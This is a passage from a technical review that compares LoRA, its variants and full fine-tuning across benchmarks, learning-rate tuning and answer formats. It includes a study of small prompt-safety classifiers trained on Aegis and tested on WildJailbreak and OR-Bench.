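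Belanec and colleagues do not explain why the untrained model scored low. The prompts told the model to respond only with one of the listed labels, but it may not have complied. Reporting the share of invalid replies and the recall for each class would distinguish the possible explanations. Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the two labels before training would too, since this method always gives a valid answer.

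Gains are smaller but easier to interpret on tasks where the model evidently gave usable answers before fine-tuning. LoRA raised the score on SST-2 from 92.2 to 95.9 and on MMLU from 57.1 to 63.1. Its median gain over the 20 label tasks was about 16 points. The mean gain was higher, at 25 points, because of large gains on QQP and WinoGrande.

### Zeros and a single learning rate

Only the three soft-prompt methods scored 0.0: P-tuning on RTE, WSC and WinoGrande, prefix tuning on WSC, and prompt tuning on WinoGrande. If these models always chose the class that F1 did not count, their accuracy could still have been around 50% on an evenly split test. The gap between P-tuning's 0.0 and LoRA's 85.7 on RTE would then greatly exaggerate LoRA's advantage.

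All seven methods used a learning rate of 0.00005, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A rate that suits one method may be much too low for another. Prompt tuning's scores on MNLI (59.9, compared with 59.2 without training) and QQP (0.7, compared with 0.5) suggest that it had barely learned those tasks. Belanec and colleagues acknowledge that soft-prompt methods would probably need settings chosen for each dataset. They count ease of use without such tuning as a merit, which is reasonable for a developer with little time, but the benchmark can't measure each method's best performance.

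A second experiment shows that the training setup can change scores substantially. It covered seven of the datasets and used five random seeds and 20 passes through the training data instead of 10. P-tuning's score on CB, an inference task with 56 test items, rose from 6.0 in the main experiment to an average of 96.6. Layer-norm tuning dropped from 92.1 to 64.0 on HellaSwag, close to the untrained model's 62.2. LoRA averaged 24.2 on WSC, with a standard deviation of 25.8, after scoring 53.6 in the main experiment. The paper does not explain the large changes in P-tuning and layer-norm tuning, so rankings from either experiment deserve caution.

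### A score that includes costs

To compare methods with different costs, Belanec and colleagues propose PEFT Soft Cost Penalties, or PSCP. It multiplies a method's average performance P by a penalty for each of three costs:

PSCP = P × (1 + M_p/C_p)^−β_p × (1 + M_f/C_f)^−β_f × (1 + M_m/C_m)^−β_m.

M_p is the number of trained weights, M_f is the extra computation needed to run the model, and M_m is the memory used in training. Their reference values C are 500 million weights, 10 trillion operations and 94 gigabytes. The exponents β set how much each quantity counts, and all three are 1 in the main results.

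For LoRA, the weight penalty is 1 / (1 + 14.7/500) = 0.97. LoRA has no computation penalty, and its memory penalty is 0.77, so its average falls from 80.1 to 60.08. BitFit trains one-ninetieth as many weights, but this raises its score by less than 3%. The memory penalties, which range from 0.69 to 0.80, have a much larger effect.

The top three PSCP scores are within 0.11 points of each other, and their order depends on the exponents. Halving β_p puts LoRA first, while doubling all three exponents puts BitFit first. The averages are also uncertain. LoRA's 27 published scores average 77.9 rather than 80.1, and those for layer-norm tuning average 75.6 rather than 77.8, perhaps because the formula uses results from several runs. BitFit leads at 59.8 if the averages are recalculated from the published scores, and the other two get about 58.5.

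PSCP also depends on the mix of tasks, and 20 of the 27 datasets are label tasks, so a method can score well on it while making the model worse at mathematics. A developer who wants a model for writing would need a separate average for the tasks that require it.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning in code and mathematics

*PEFT-Bench* has no full fine-tuning baseline, so it can't show whether updating all the weights would have avoided the drop on GSM8K. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a different model, Llama 2 7B, and tuned the learning rate for each method. They tested code with HumanEval, which runs the generated programs, and mathematics with GSM8K.

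One part of the study used instruction data, meaning questions paired with answers. The other used continued pretraining, in which the model learns to predict ordinary code or web pages about mathematics. The table shows the best results for full fine-tuning and for LoRA at rank 256, the highest rank tested.

| Training data | Training tokens in the dataset | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
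| Code instructions | 73 million | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics instructions | 103 million | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Code, continued pretraining | 20 billion | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 14.7 billion | 20.3% | 29.3% |

(The dataset sizes count each text once. Some models saw the same data several times.)

LoRA matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning on the instruction data, but only at a high enough rank. For code, it scored 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64 after four passes through the data. For mathematics, it scored 62.4% at rank 64, nearly matching full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems in English are closer to the model's pretraining data than code is.

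With continued pretraining, LoRA trailed at every rank, and the gap grew with more data. The 9-point gap in mathematics is clear. The 4-point gap in code is less certain on its own because HumanEval is so small, but chance is a less likely explanation because the gap grew steadily.

These results also show that LoRA can improve written mathematics. Llama 2 7B gained substantially on GSM8K from a dataset of 395,000 questions and answers, many of them reworded training problems. In *PEFT-Bench*, a newer model that already solved most of the test problems got worse after training on only 7,473 examples. The starting model and the training data must therefore matter as well as the fine-tuning method.

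Biderman and colleagues used label tasks to measure what models forgot while learning to write code or solve math problems. They averaged accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the average was 61.7% for LoRA at rank 256 and 54.5% for full fine-tuning. After training on code instructions, it was 50.9% for LoRA at rank 64 and 41.4% for full fine-tuning. In mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 caused almost as much forgetting as full fine-tuning.

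LoRA also kept the model's programs more varied than full fine-tuning did. Over 50 attempts at each HumanEval problem, the fully fine-tuned model produced fewer distinct programs than the original model, and the LoRA model fell between the two. This measure is coarse because it counts two programs as distinct even if they differ only in formatting. Still, a test that accepts one label per question can't measure variety.

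Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, GSM8K and MMLU, even at lower ranks, when they trained on Tülu-v2-mix, which combines conversations with many other tasks. Ivison and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, had found a version of LoRA worse than full fine-tuning on the same collection. Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning in open generation thus seems to depend on the details of training, even when the data are the same.

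### Dataset size and rank

*LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives two conditions under which LoRA should match full fine-tuning. Developers must apply LoRA to all layers, especially the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the weights, and it must have enough trainable weights to store the information in the training data.

The experiments covered Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and a range of learning rates. On two datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, high-rank LoRA learned at almost the same rate as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank LoRA kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so using the same learning rate for both would put at least one at a disadvantage.

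A rough calculation reconciles these results with those of Biderman and colleagues. Thinking Machines cite research suggesting that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and estimate that a typical dataset contains at most about 1 bit per token. When LoRA is applied to every matrix in Llama 2 7B, it has about 40 million trainable weights at rank 16, 160 million at rank 64 and 640 million at rank 256. At 2 bits per weight, it could store at most about 80 million, 320 million and 1.3 billion bits, respectively.

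The 73 million tokens of code instructions are close to the limit at rank 16 but far below it at rank 256, where LoRA matched full fine-tuning. The 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining are about 15 times the rank-256 limit. The estimate does not explain why rank 64, which should have been sufficient for the code instructions, still trailed by 8 points. It counts the bits needed to memorise a dataset and does not measure how quickly a given rank can learn.

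The same estimate casts doubt on one explanation for the GSM8K result in *PEFT-Bench*. Belanec and colleagues suggest that the methods may train too few weights to improve reasoning. But LoRA's 14.7 million weights could store about 29 million bits, while the 7,473 training solutions would contain fewer than 8 million even if each were 1,000 tokens long. BitFit had far less capacity and scored 68.3, against 69.1 for LoRA. More likely causes are the training settings or the training solutions, which may have replaced a better way of working through problems. LoRA also covered only three of the seven weight matrices in each layer, so the setup did not meet the first of the two conditions.

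Thinking Machines found parity in supervised training by measuring log loss, the average of −log P over the tokens of reference answers. A low loss means that the model predicts those answers well when it sees the correct text before each token. It does not show that the answers the model writes on its own are equally good, because an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

The reinforcement learning experiments tested written answers more directly, by having the model write solutions to mathematics problems and rewarding the correct ones. LoRA matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning even at rank 1. This makes sense because each solution supplies only about one bit of information, which is whether it was correct. For 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, that is 320,000 bits, while rank-1 LoRA has about 3 million weights. A writing task can therefore require as little capacity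 as a label task if the training signal is equally small.

### Data that help with MMLU but not with chat

The choice of training data can have opposite effects on label scores and written answers. *QLoRA* (2023) introduced a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits each. It compared eight training datasets on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using MMLU and the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 chat requests. GPT-4 graded the chat replies, and the Vicuna scores below are percentages of ChatGPT's score. The models in the table all have 13 billion parameters.

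| Training data | MMLU | Vicuna chat score |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN v2 | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Unnatural Instructions | 48.1% | 60.5% |
| Alpaca | 47.8% | 69.4% |
| OASST1 | 46.4% | 90.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 44.6% | 62.5% |
| Longform | 43.2% | 53.6% |
| Chip2 | 41.6% | 59.5% |
| Self-Instruct | 33.3% | 49.1% |

Of the eight training sets, FLAN v2, which combines many existing language datasets, gave the best MMLU score and the worst chat score. Ouyang and colleagues had found a similar weakness in an earlier FLAN collection. OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, gave by far the best chat score, but its MMLU score was slightly below the model's 46.9% before fine-tuning.

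The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.14, but it rises to 0.71 without FLAN v2. MMLU scores were therefore a fair guide to chat performance among the other seven datasets, though they did not reflect how much better OASST1 was.

GPT-4's grades are also imperfect. It tended to give higher scores to whichever reply came first, so the reported scores average both orders. Its ranking of systems correlated at 0.55 with people's, and agreement on individual replies was weaker (κ = 0.25). But the 43-point gap between OASST1 and FLAN v2 is several times the reported margins of error, and the same pattern appeared at all four model sizes. At 65 billion parameters, FLAN v2 scored 63.9% on MMLU to OASST1's 62.2%, but only 48.4% in chat to OASST1's 99.3%.

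### Equal accuracy with different weights

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which LoRA nearly matched full fine-tuning on label tasks but added new directions to RoBERTa-base's weights. Full fine-tuning averaged 78.8% over the six tasks, and LoRA at rank 8 averaged 78.6%.

They found the new directions with singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix stretches its input along each. Full fine-tuning made only small changes to the existing directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues call LoRA's new ones intruder dimensions. A direction y in the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

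max over i of cos(y, xᵢ) < ε,

where the xᵢ are the directions of the original matrix and ε is a chosen threshold. In other words, it doesn't closely match any direction that was there before.

To link intruders to forgetting, they measured forgetting as how much worse the model had become at predicting text like its pretraining data. After training on QQP with LoRA at rank 8, they reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 70% of its size. This removed a third of the forgetting without changing accuracy on QQP. Weakening comparable original directions made forgetting worse. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics, reducing the intruders to 30% of their size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%.

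The damage did not show up in either kind of test score, so a test that requires written solutions can fail to detect it, as a label test can. How well a model predicts pretraining text is also only an indirect measure of how well it writes, and RoBERTa does not write.

LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning in these experiments, as Biderman and colleagues had found. At high learning rates, however, it produced more intruders and forgot more, with no corresponding change in accuracy. It also forgot more than full fine-tuning when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the six tasks one after another. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the first task, but each new task added more intruders, and its accuracy on earlier tasks fell faster.

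## Does the answer format or the training setup decide which fine-tuning method wins?

The training setup, above all the learning rate, has so far decided more of these comparisons than the answer format. When researchers tune the learning rate separately for each method, full fine-tuning can lose its lead over LoRA on a label task, and most differences between LoRA and its variants shrink to a point or two. It matters little whether the model gives its label through a classification head or as a generated word. Training the model to add a written reason may matter more, although the learning rate could account for part of that effect.

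### One task, two models and three targets

*PEFT-Bench* gave every method the same learning rate, and other studies changed the base model or training length along with the answer format. In October 2026, Alderete and colleagues published an experiment designed to separate these factors. They trained models to label user prompts as safe or unsafe, using 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0.

The two models come from Ettin, a family of matched pairs. One is an encoder, like BERT, and the other is a decoder, which uses only the words before each token and can therefore generate text. Both have about 400 million weights in 28 layers and learned from the same 2 trillion tokens of text.

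The decoder learned to answer in one of three ways: through a new classification head, with a generated verdict ("safe" or "unsafe"), or with a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. The encoder can't write a reason, so it had only the head. Alderete and colleagues trained each combination with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, using 15 random seeds, or nine where the model wrote reasons. LoRA at rank 16 trained 8.1 million weights, and full fine-tuning trained 396 million. The learning rates were 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, because Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times higher.

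Aegis contains no written reasons, so another model, Ministral 3 8B, generated them from each prompt and its human label. For a question about traffic congestion, it wrote that the prompt asks for "real-time, location-based traffic information", which it called neutral. The reason comes after the verdict, and the test scores only the verdict, so writing reasons can affect the fine-tuned model's label only by changing its weights during training.

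Alderete and colleagues expected LoRA to fall further behind as the target became more demanding. LoRA leaves the output layer frozen, so generating a verdict seemed harder for it than training a new two-way head, and generating a whole sentence seemed harder still. The table shows balanced accuracy on 1,709 test prompts, where chance is 50%.

| Model and target | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Lead of full fine-tuning (pp) | 90% interval |
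|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head | 82.6% | 84.6% | 2.06 | 1.17 to 2.95 |
| Decoder, head | 78.0% | 80.8% | 2.75 | 1.87 to 3.64 |
| Decoder, verdict | 78.7% | 81.3% | 2.65 | 1.59 to 3.70 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | 82.7% | 82.6% | −0.08 | −1.25 to 1.08 |
| Encoder, head, both rates tuned | 84.4% | 84.1% | −0.37 | −0.75 to 0.00 |

Full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2 to 3 points whenever the models learned from labels alone. Replacing the decoder's head with a generated verdict raised LoRA by 0.67 points and full fine-tuning by 0.57, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Adding a written reason had the opposite of the predicted effect, raising LoRA by 4.0 points and full fine-tuning by only 1.3, which closed the gap.

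The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. With full fine-tuning and a head, the encoder beat the decoder by 3.9 points. Comparing a fully fine-tuned encoder with a decoder trained with LoRA would show a gap of 6.6 points, but readers could learn little about LoRA from it because the model and the method both differ.

### How to show that two methods are equally good

Researchers often conclude that two methods perform equally well because the difference between them is not statistically significant. But a small or noisy experiment will also fail to find a significant difference, even if a large one exists. An equivalence test requires positive evidence that the difference is small.

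Before running the experiment, Alderete and colleagues chose a margin of 2 points, the largest difference they would still count as negligible. They then ran two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that full fine-tuning leads by 2 points or more and the other to rule out that it trails by that much. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and 2.

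For the encoder, the scores had standard deviations across seeds of 1.99 points with LoRA and 0.39 with full fine-tuning. With 15 seeds each, the standard error of the difference is

√((1.99² + 0.39²) / 15) = 0.52 points.

Multiplying by 1.70, the value of the *t* distribution for this sample size, gives 0.89, so the interval is 2.06 ± 0.89, or [1.17, 2.95]. The interval excludes zero, which is good evidence that full fine-tuning was better at these learning rates. But it includes values above and below the margin of 2, so the lead may or may not be small enough to ignore, and the equivalence test is inconclusive. After tuning, the interval was [−0.75, 0.00], which is well inside the margin, so the two methods count as equivalent.

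The first verdict depends on the margin. The untuned methods would count as equivalent with a margin of 3 points but as different with a margin of 1 point. The tuned methods would be equivalent with a margin of 1, 2 or 3 points. The 2-point margin is roughly twice the standard error of a single run on this test set, so it reflects the precision of the test more than any practical need. A company that screens millions of prompts might care about a difference of one point.

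### Tuning both learning rates

To tune the encoder, Alderete and colleagues tried six learning rates for each method, with five seeds per rate, and compared them on 1,099 separate validation prompts. Each rate in the table is a multiple of the method's original rate.

| Learning rate | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| × 1/8 | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| × 1/4 | **86.9%** | **86.8%** |
| × 1/2 | 86.2% | 86.8% |
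| × 1 (original) | 83.6% | 86.6% |
| × 2.5 | 80.5% | 84.8% |
| × 5 | 68.0% | 83.2% |

The best learning rate on this task was a quarter of the original for both methods, so LoRA's best rate was still ten times that of full fine-tuning. At the original rates, LoRA lost more than 3 points, while full fine-tuning lost almost nothing. A setup that gives each method a conventional rate can therefore look fair and still favour the method that is less sensitive to a poorly chosen rate.

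On the test prompts, tuning raised LoRA by 1.9 points and lowered full fine-tuning by 0.6. Even without that small fall, the gap would have nearly closed, with tuned LoRA only about 0.2 points behind full fine-tuning at its original rate. Tuning also cut the standard deviation of LoRA's scores across seeds from 1.99 to 0.65, so a researcher who trained only one or two models would have been much less likely to get a misleadingly low score.

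### Why might a written reason help?

Alderete and colleagues did not run the same search over the decoder's learning rates, which weakens the result about written reasons. When they retrained the verdict-only LoRA model at half the original rate, its balanced accuracy rose from 78.7% to 80.4%. That reduces the benefit of writing a reason from 4.0 to 2.3 points and leaves verdict-only LoRA only about one point behind full fine-tuning. They did not retrain the model that writes reasons, which might also improve at a lower rate, so the size of the benefit when both are well tuned is unknown.

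There is moderate evidence that a reason helps LoRA more than it helps full fine-tuning. LoRA gained 2.7 points more from it, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 4.6. This difference remained significant under one of two standard corrections for multiple comparisons, but not under the stricter one.

Alderete and colleagues also tried to find out what it is about the reason that helps. It might be the longer target, the agreement between reason and label, or the information about the particular prompt. They retrained the LoRA decoder at its original rate with three substitutes for the reason:

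- With the same sentence after every verdict, about as long as an average reason, balanced accuracy was 78.2%, slightly below the 78.7% for the verdict alone.
- With a reason borrowed from any other prompt, it was 80.3%.
- With a reason borrowed from another prompt that had the same label, it was 81.1%.

Training with the prompt's own reason gave 82.7%. Extra length alone evidently doesn't help, at least when the extra words never change. The model learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps, and the sentence then added almost nothing to the loss. The model could not predict the borrowed reasons, so they added to the loss throughout training. Alderete and colleagues suggest that LoRA may depend more on this continuing signal than full fine-tuning does, but they have not tested full fine-tuning with the substitutes.

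Surprisingly, training on a reason written for a different prompt, sometimes with the wrong label, still helped. Part of the benefit may come from making up for a learning rate that was too high, since the verdict-only model at half the rate did about as well as the models with borrowed reasons. The comparison between the substitutes is also fragile. They ran on a later version of the software, and the checks could not rule out a shift of 0.15 to 0.46 points between versions, which would change some of the conclusions.

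### Prompts from other sources

Alderete and colleagues also tested the models on prompts from WildJailbreak and OR-Bench, which differ from those in Aegis. WildJailbreak contains synthetic requests, many rewritten to disguise a harmful purpose or to make a harmless request look suspicious. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a request to draft a scene about a scientist whose experiments are all ethical and safe, and a smaller set of harmful prompts. For comparison, the researchers gave the same prompts to Ministral 3 8B, which had instructions but no training on the task.

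The table shows balanced accuracy for Aegis, WildJailbreak and ToxicChat, and the share of prompts flagged as unsafe for OR-Bench. All the trained models used the original learning rates.

| Model | Aegis | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, harmless | OR-Bench, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, verdict, LoRA | 78.7% | 55.7% | 76.8% | 66.0% | 81.8% |
| Decoder, verdict, full | 81.3% | 57.7% | 77.8% | 45.7% | 73.9% |
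| Decoder, reason, LoRA | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 29.1% | 88.4% |
| Decoder, reason, full | 82.6% | 68.7% | 86.3% | 34.2% | 93.0% |
| Encoder, head, LoRA | 82.6% | 63.8% | 79.1% | 37.9% | 89.0% |
| Encoder, head, full | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% | 92.7% |
| Prompted 8B, verdict | 76.8% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 2.6% | 94.7% |

(The decoders with a head did about as badly on new data as those that generated only a verdict.)

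Every trained model beat the prompted 8B model on Aegis but lost to it on WildJailbreak. The trained models also flagged 27% to 66% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, while the 8B model flagged only 2% to 3% and caught more of the harmful prompts than any of them. The fully fine-tuned encoder scored highest on Aegis, so a company that chose its filter by those scores would block more than a quarter of these harmless prompts.

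Raising the flagging threshold would not fix this. On OR-Bench, the 8B model scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one 99% of the time. For models with a head, this figure ranged from 65% for the decoder with LoRA to 92% for the fully fine-tuned encoder. With thresholds set to catch as many harmful prompts as the 8B model did, these models would flag 30% to 87% of the harmless ones.

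The comparison does not show that prompting is better than fine-tuning in general. Ministral is about twenty times larger than the trained models, comes from a different family, and may have been pretrained on these public test sets.

The answer format had a clearer effect on WildJailbreak and OR-Bench than on Aegis. With LoRA, adding a reason raised balanced accuracy on WildJailbreak by 13 points and cut the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged from 66% to 29%. Even the borrowed reasons cut it to between 41% and 44%. But these false-alarm rates vary greatly between runs, so one trained model gives a poor estimate of its method's rate. For the encoder with LoRA, the standard deviation across seeds was almost 20 points.

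Putting a prompt in capital letters can change which method wins. When Alderete and colleagues put the whole Aegis prompt in capitals, every trained model lost 8 to 23 points. On the encoder, full fine-tuning's lead grew from 2.1 to 6.3 points. On the decoder with a head, LoRA went from 2.8 points behind to 2.9 points ahead. The equivalence between the tuned methods therefore applies to prompts written normally, and it may not extend to the other test sets.

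### Are the newer LoRA variants better than LoRA?

Papers that propose LoRA variants usually compare them with ordinary LoRA on written tasks or on the commonsense suite. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 such papers and found that 46, including *LoRA-DA* and *FlexLoRA*, had used a fixed learning rate for the LoRA baseline. They applied a strict criterion, counting a rate as tuned only if a paper tried at least three values.

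Lee and colleagues then tuned LoRA and nine variants. Some variants change where training starts. PiSSA, for example, starts with the strongest directions of the original weight matrix instead of an update of zero. Others change the structure of the update or how the optimiser adjusts it. The table shows average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems for Gemma 3 1B, trained at rank 128.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
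|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.00011 | 15.7% | 19.5% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | **20.7%** |
| 0.00036 | 19.7% | 20.6% |
| 0.00063 | **20.5%** | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

A paper's choice of learning rate could decide which method it reports as better. PiSSA leads by almost 4 points at a rate of 0.00011, and LoRA leads by more than 4 points at 0.0011. When each method uses its best rate, the difference is 0.2 points.

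The best learning rate depends on how sharply the loss curves around the starting point, because large steps can overshoot the minimum when the curvature is high. Lee and colleagues measured this curvature by the largest eigenvalue λ_max of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. In theory, the best learning rate is roughly proportional to 1/λ_max. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA started with about ten times LoRA's curvature and worked best at about a tenth of LoRA's learning rate. The relationship was looser for two other variants, which had up to 100 times higher curvature but a best rate only 18 times lower.

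After tuning, the best and worst methods usually differed by at most 1 to 2 points. On mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B, all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. The largest gap, 2.15 points, was on code at rank 4.

The claim about all nine variants rests on only two combinations of model and task, because Lee and colleagues tested only four variants on the others. One of the two is weak evidence. When they trained Gemma 3 1B on commonsense questions, every method peaked at about 37%, while guessing on the eight commonsense datasets would give about 35%. The methods may have tied there because none learned the task. Lee and colleagues also name an exception they did not test, LoRA-One, whose developers reported a lead of about 2 points after a thorough search of learning rates.

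He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 training runs with 20 variants. They covered both answer formats by fine-tuning the encoder RoBERTa-base on GLUE's label tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and code that it had to write out. In both formats, LoRA at a good learning rate matched or beat most of the variants.

On GSM8K's mathematics problems, LoRA-GA, a variant of LoRA, scored 64.1% to LoRA's 52.8% at a learning rate of 0.000001. At 0.0001, LoRA reached 75.51% and the best variant, LoRA+, reached 75.59%, a difference of one problem out of 1,319. He and colleagues attribute LoRA-GA's lead at the lower rate to its larger first training steps. LoRA starts with very small gradients, and LoRA-GA's are about 100 times larger, which helps only when the learning rate is too low. The study used a single random seed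 and a single rank for most methods, so its evidence that large leads disappear at a higher learning rate is stronger than its evidence for any ranking of the methods.

### A variant that kept its lead

In *One Rate Is Not Enough*, published in September 2026, Wang and colleagues report that their variant, AnLR-LoRA, beats ordinary LoRA even at LoRA's best learning rate. A rank-*r* update is a sum of *r* simple components, each made from one column of B and one row of A:

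BA = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bᵣaᵣ.

In ordinary LoRA, all components share one learning rate, but Wang and colleagues found that some change much faster than others. AnLR-LoRA multiplies each component's learning rate by a separate factor and updates these factors throughout training. Components that change slowly but in a consistent direction take larger steps, and fast or erratic ones take smaller steps. The factors average one within each matrix, so the method redistributes the learning rate without raising it overall.

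Wang and colleagues tested six learning rates on the commonsense suite with LLaMA 2 7B. LoRA did best at 0.0002, averaging 77.6% to AnLR-LoRA's 80.9%. AnLR-LoRA's lead was larger at every other rate and reached 13.7 points at the lowest. At 0.0002, AnLR-LoRA led on all eight datasets, by 0.5 to 7.4 points. This is more convincing than the paper's main comparison at 0.0001, where most of the lead came from OpenBookQA. Even with the better of these two rates chosen for each dataset, LoRA would average 79.8%, still below AnLR-LoRA's best of 81.0%.

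This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the main comparison is imprecise because each method had only three runs and LoRA's scores had a standard deviation of 1.85 points. A 95% interval for the 3.5-point lead at a learning rate of 0.0001 runs from roughly −1 to 8. Second, rsLoRA, which mainly rescales the update, also beat LoRA by 1.4 points when each had its best learning rate. Lee and colleagues cite work suggesting that tuning the scale is equivalent in theory to tuning the learning rate. If so, rsLoRA should have no real advantage once both methods are tuned, and a lead of about 1.4 points could come from noise or from gaps between the rates tested.

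The other comparisons in the paper used one shared learning rate. On Llama 3 8B, AnLR-LoRA beat LoRA by 4.3 points, but LoRA+, which gives A and B separate learning rates, came within 0.3 points of AnLR-LoRA. The shared rate probably lowered ordinary LoRA's score. On tasks with written answers, AnLR-LoRA scored 61.9% on GSM8K to LoRA's 59.6%, and 28.0% on HumanEval to LoRA's 24.4%, a difference of six programs out of 164. Those leads may be real, but they were measured without a search of learning rates, and similar leads disappeared in the other two studies.

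AnLR-LoRA casts doubt on the idea that no variant can improve much on LoRA, but it does not contradict Lee and colleagues' measurements, because it appeared later and was not among their nine variants. An independent comparison with more seeds, several models, and both label and writing tasks would show whether AnLR-LoRA is an exception.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A comparison of two fine-tuning methods should use the same pretrained model, training examples and target for both, and the same test questions, prompt and readout. The learning rate is an exception, because using the same rate for both can favour one method. Instead, each method should be tried at the same number of rates, spread widely enough that its best rate is not at the edge of the range.

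The rate should also be chosen on data other than the test prompts. In an earlier search, Alderete and colleagues compared LoRA's rates on the test prompts and found gains of 1.0 to 1.3 points. They calculated that picking the best of five equally good rates would produce an apparent gain of 1.03 points by chance, and moved the search to the validation prompts. Both Lee and colleagues and He and colleagues appear to have taken each method's best score directly from the test results, which inflates scores just as choosing a checkpoint on the test data does.

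Such care doesn't have to be expensive for small models. Alderete and colleagues spent $88.60 on rented computing for their whole project. The cost rises quickly with model size, which may be why so many papers on larger models reuse settings from earlier work.

These results apply most directly to small models that sort English prompts into two classes. The experiments used one training set and one LoRA rank, and one model wrote all the reasons. Other studies suggest that the gap between parameter-efficient methods and full fine-tuning narrows as models grow, so an untuned LoRA might trail full fine-tuning by less in a larger model.

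Like the commonsense suite, this task needs little of LoRA's capacity. The targets, including the reasons, total only about a million tokens, while LoRA's 8.1 million weights could store about 16 million bits by Thinking Machines' estimate. We can't expect tuning to close every gap, since LoRA still trailed full fine-tuning in Biderman and colleagues' continued pretraining after they tuned both learning rates.

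Some of the models learned to write reasons, but Alderete and colleagues scored only the verdicts for accuracy. They also checked that the reasons were consistent with the verdicts, and a classifier that read only the reason could recover the model's verdict about 97% of the time under both methods. But a reason can be consistent with a wrong verdict, or be a poor argument for a correct one. Equal accuracy on the labels therefore doesn't show whether LoRA and full fine-tuning produce equally good explanations.
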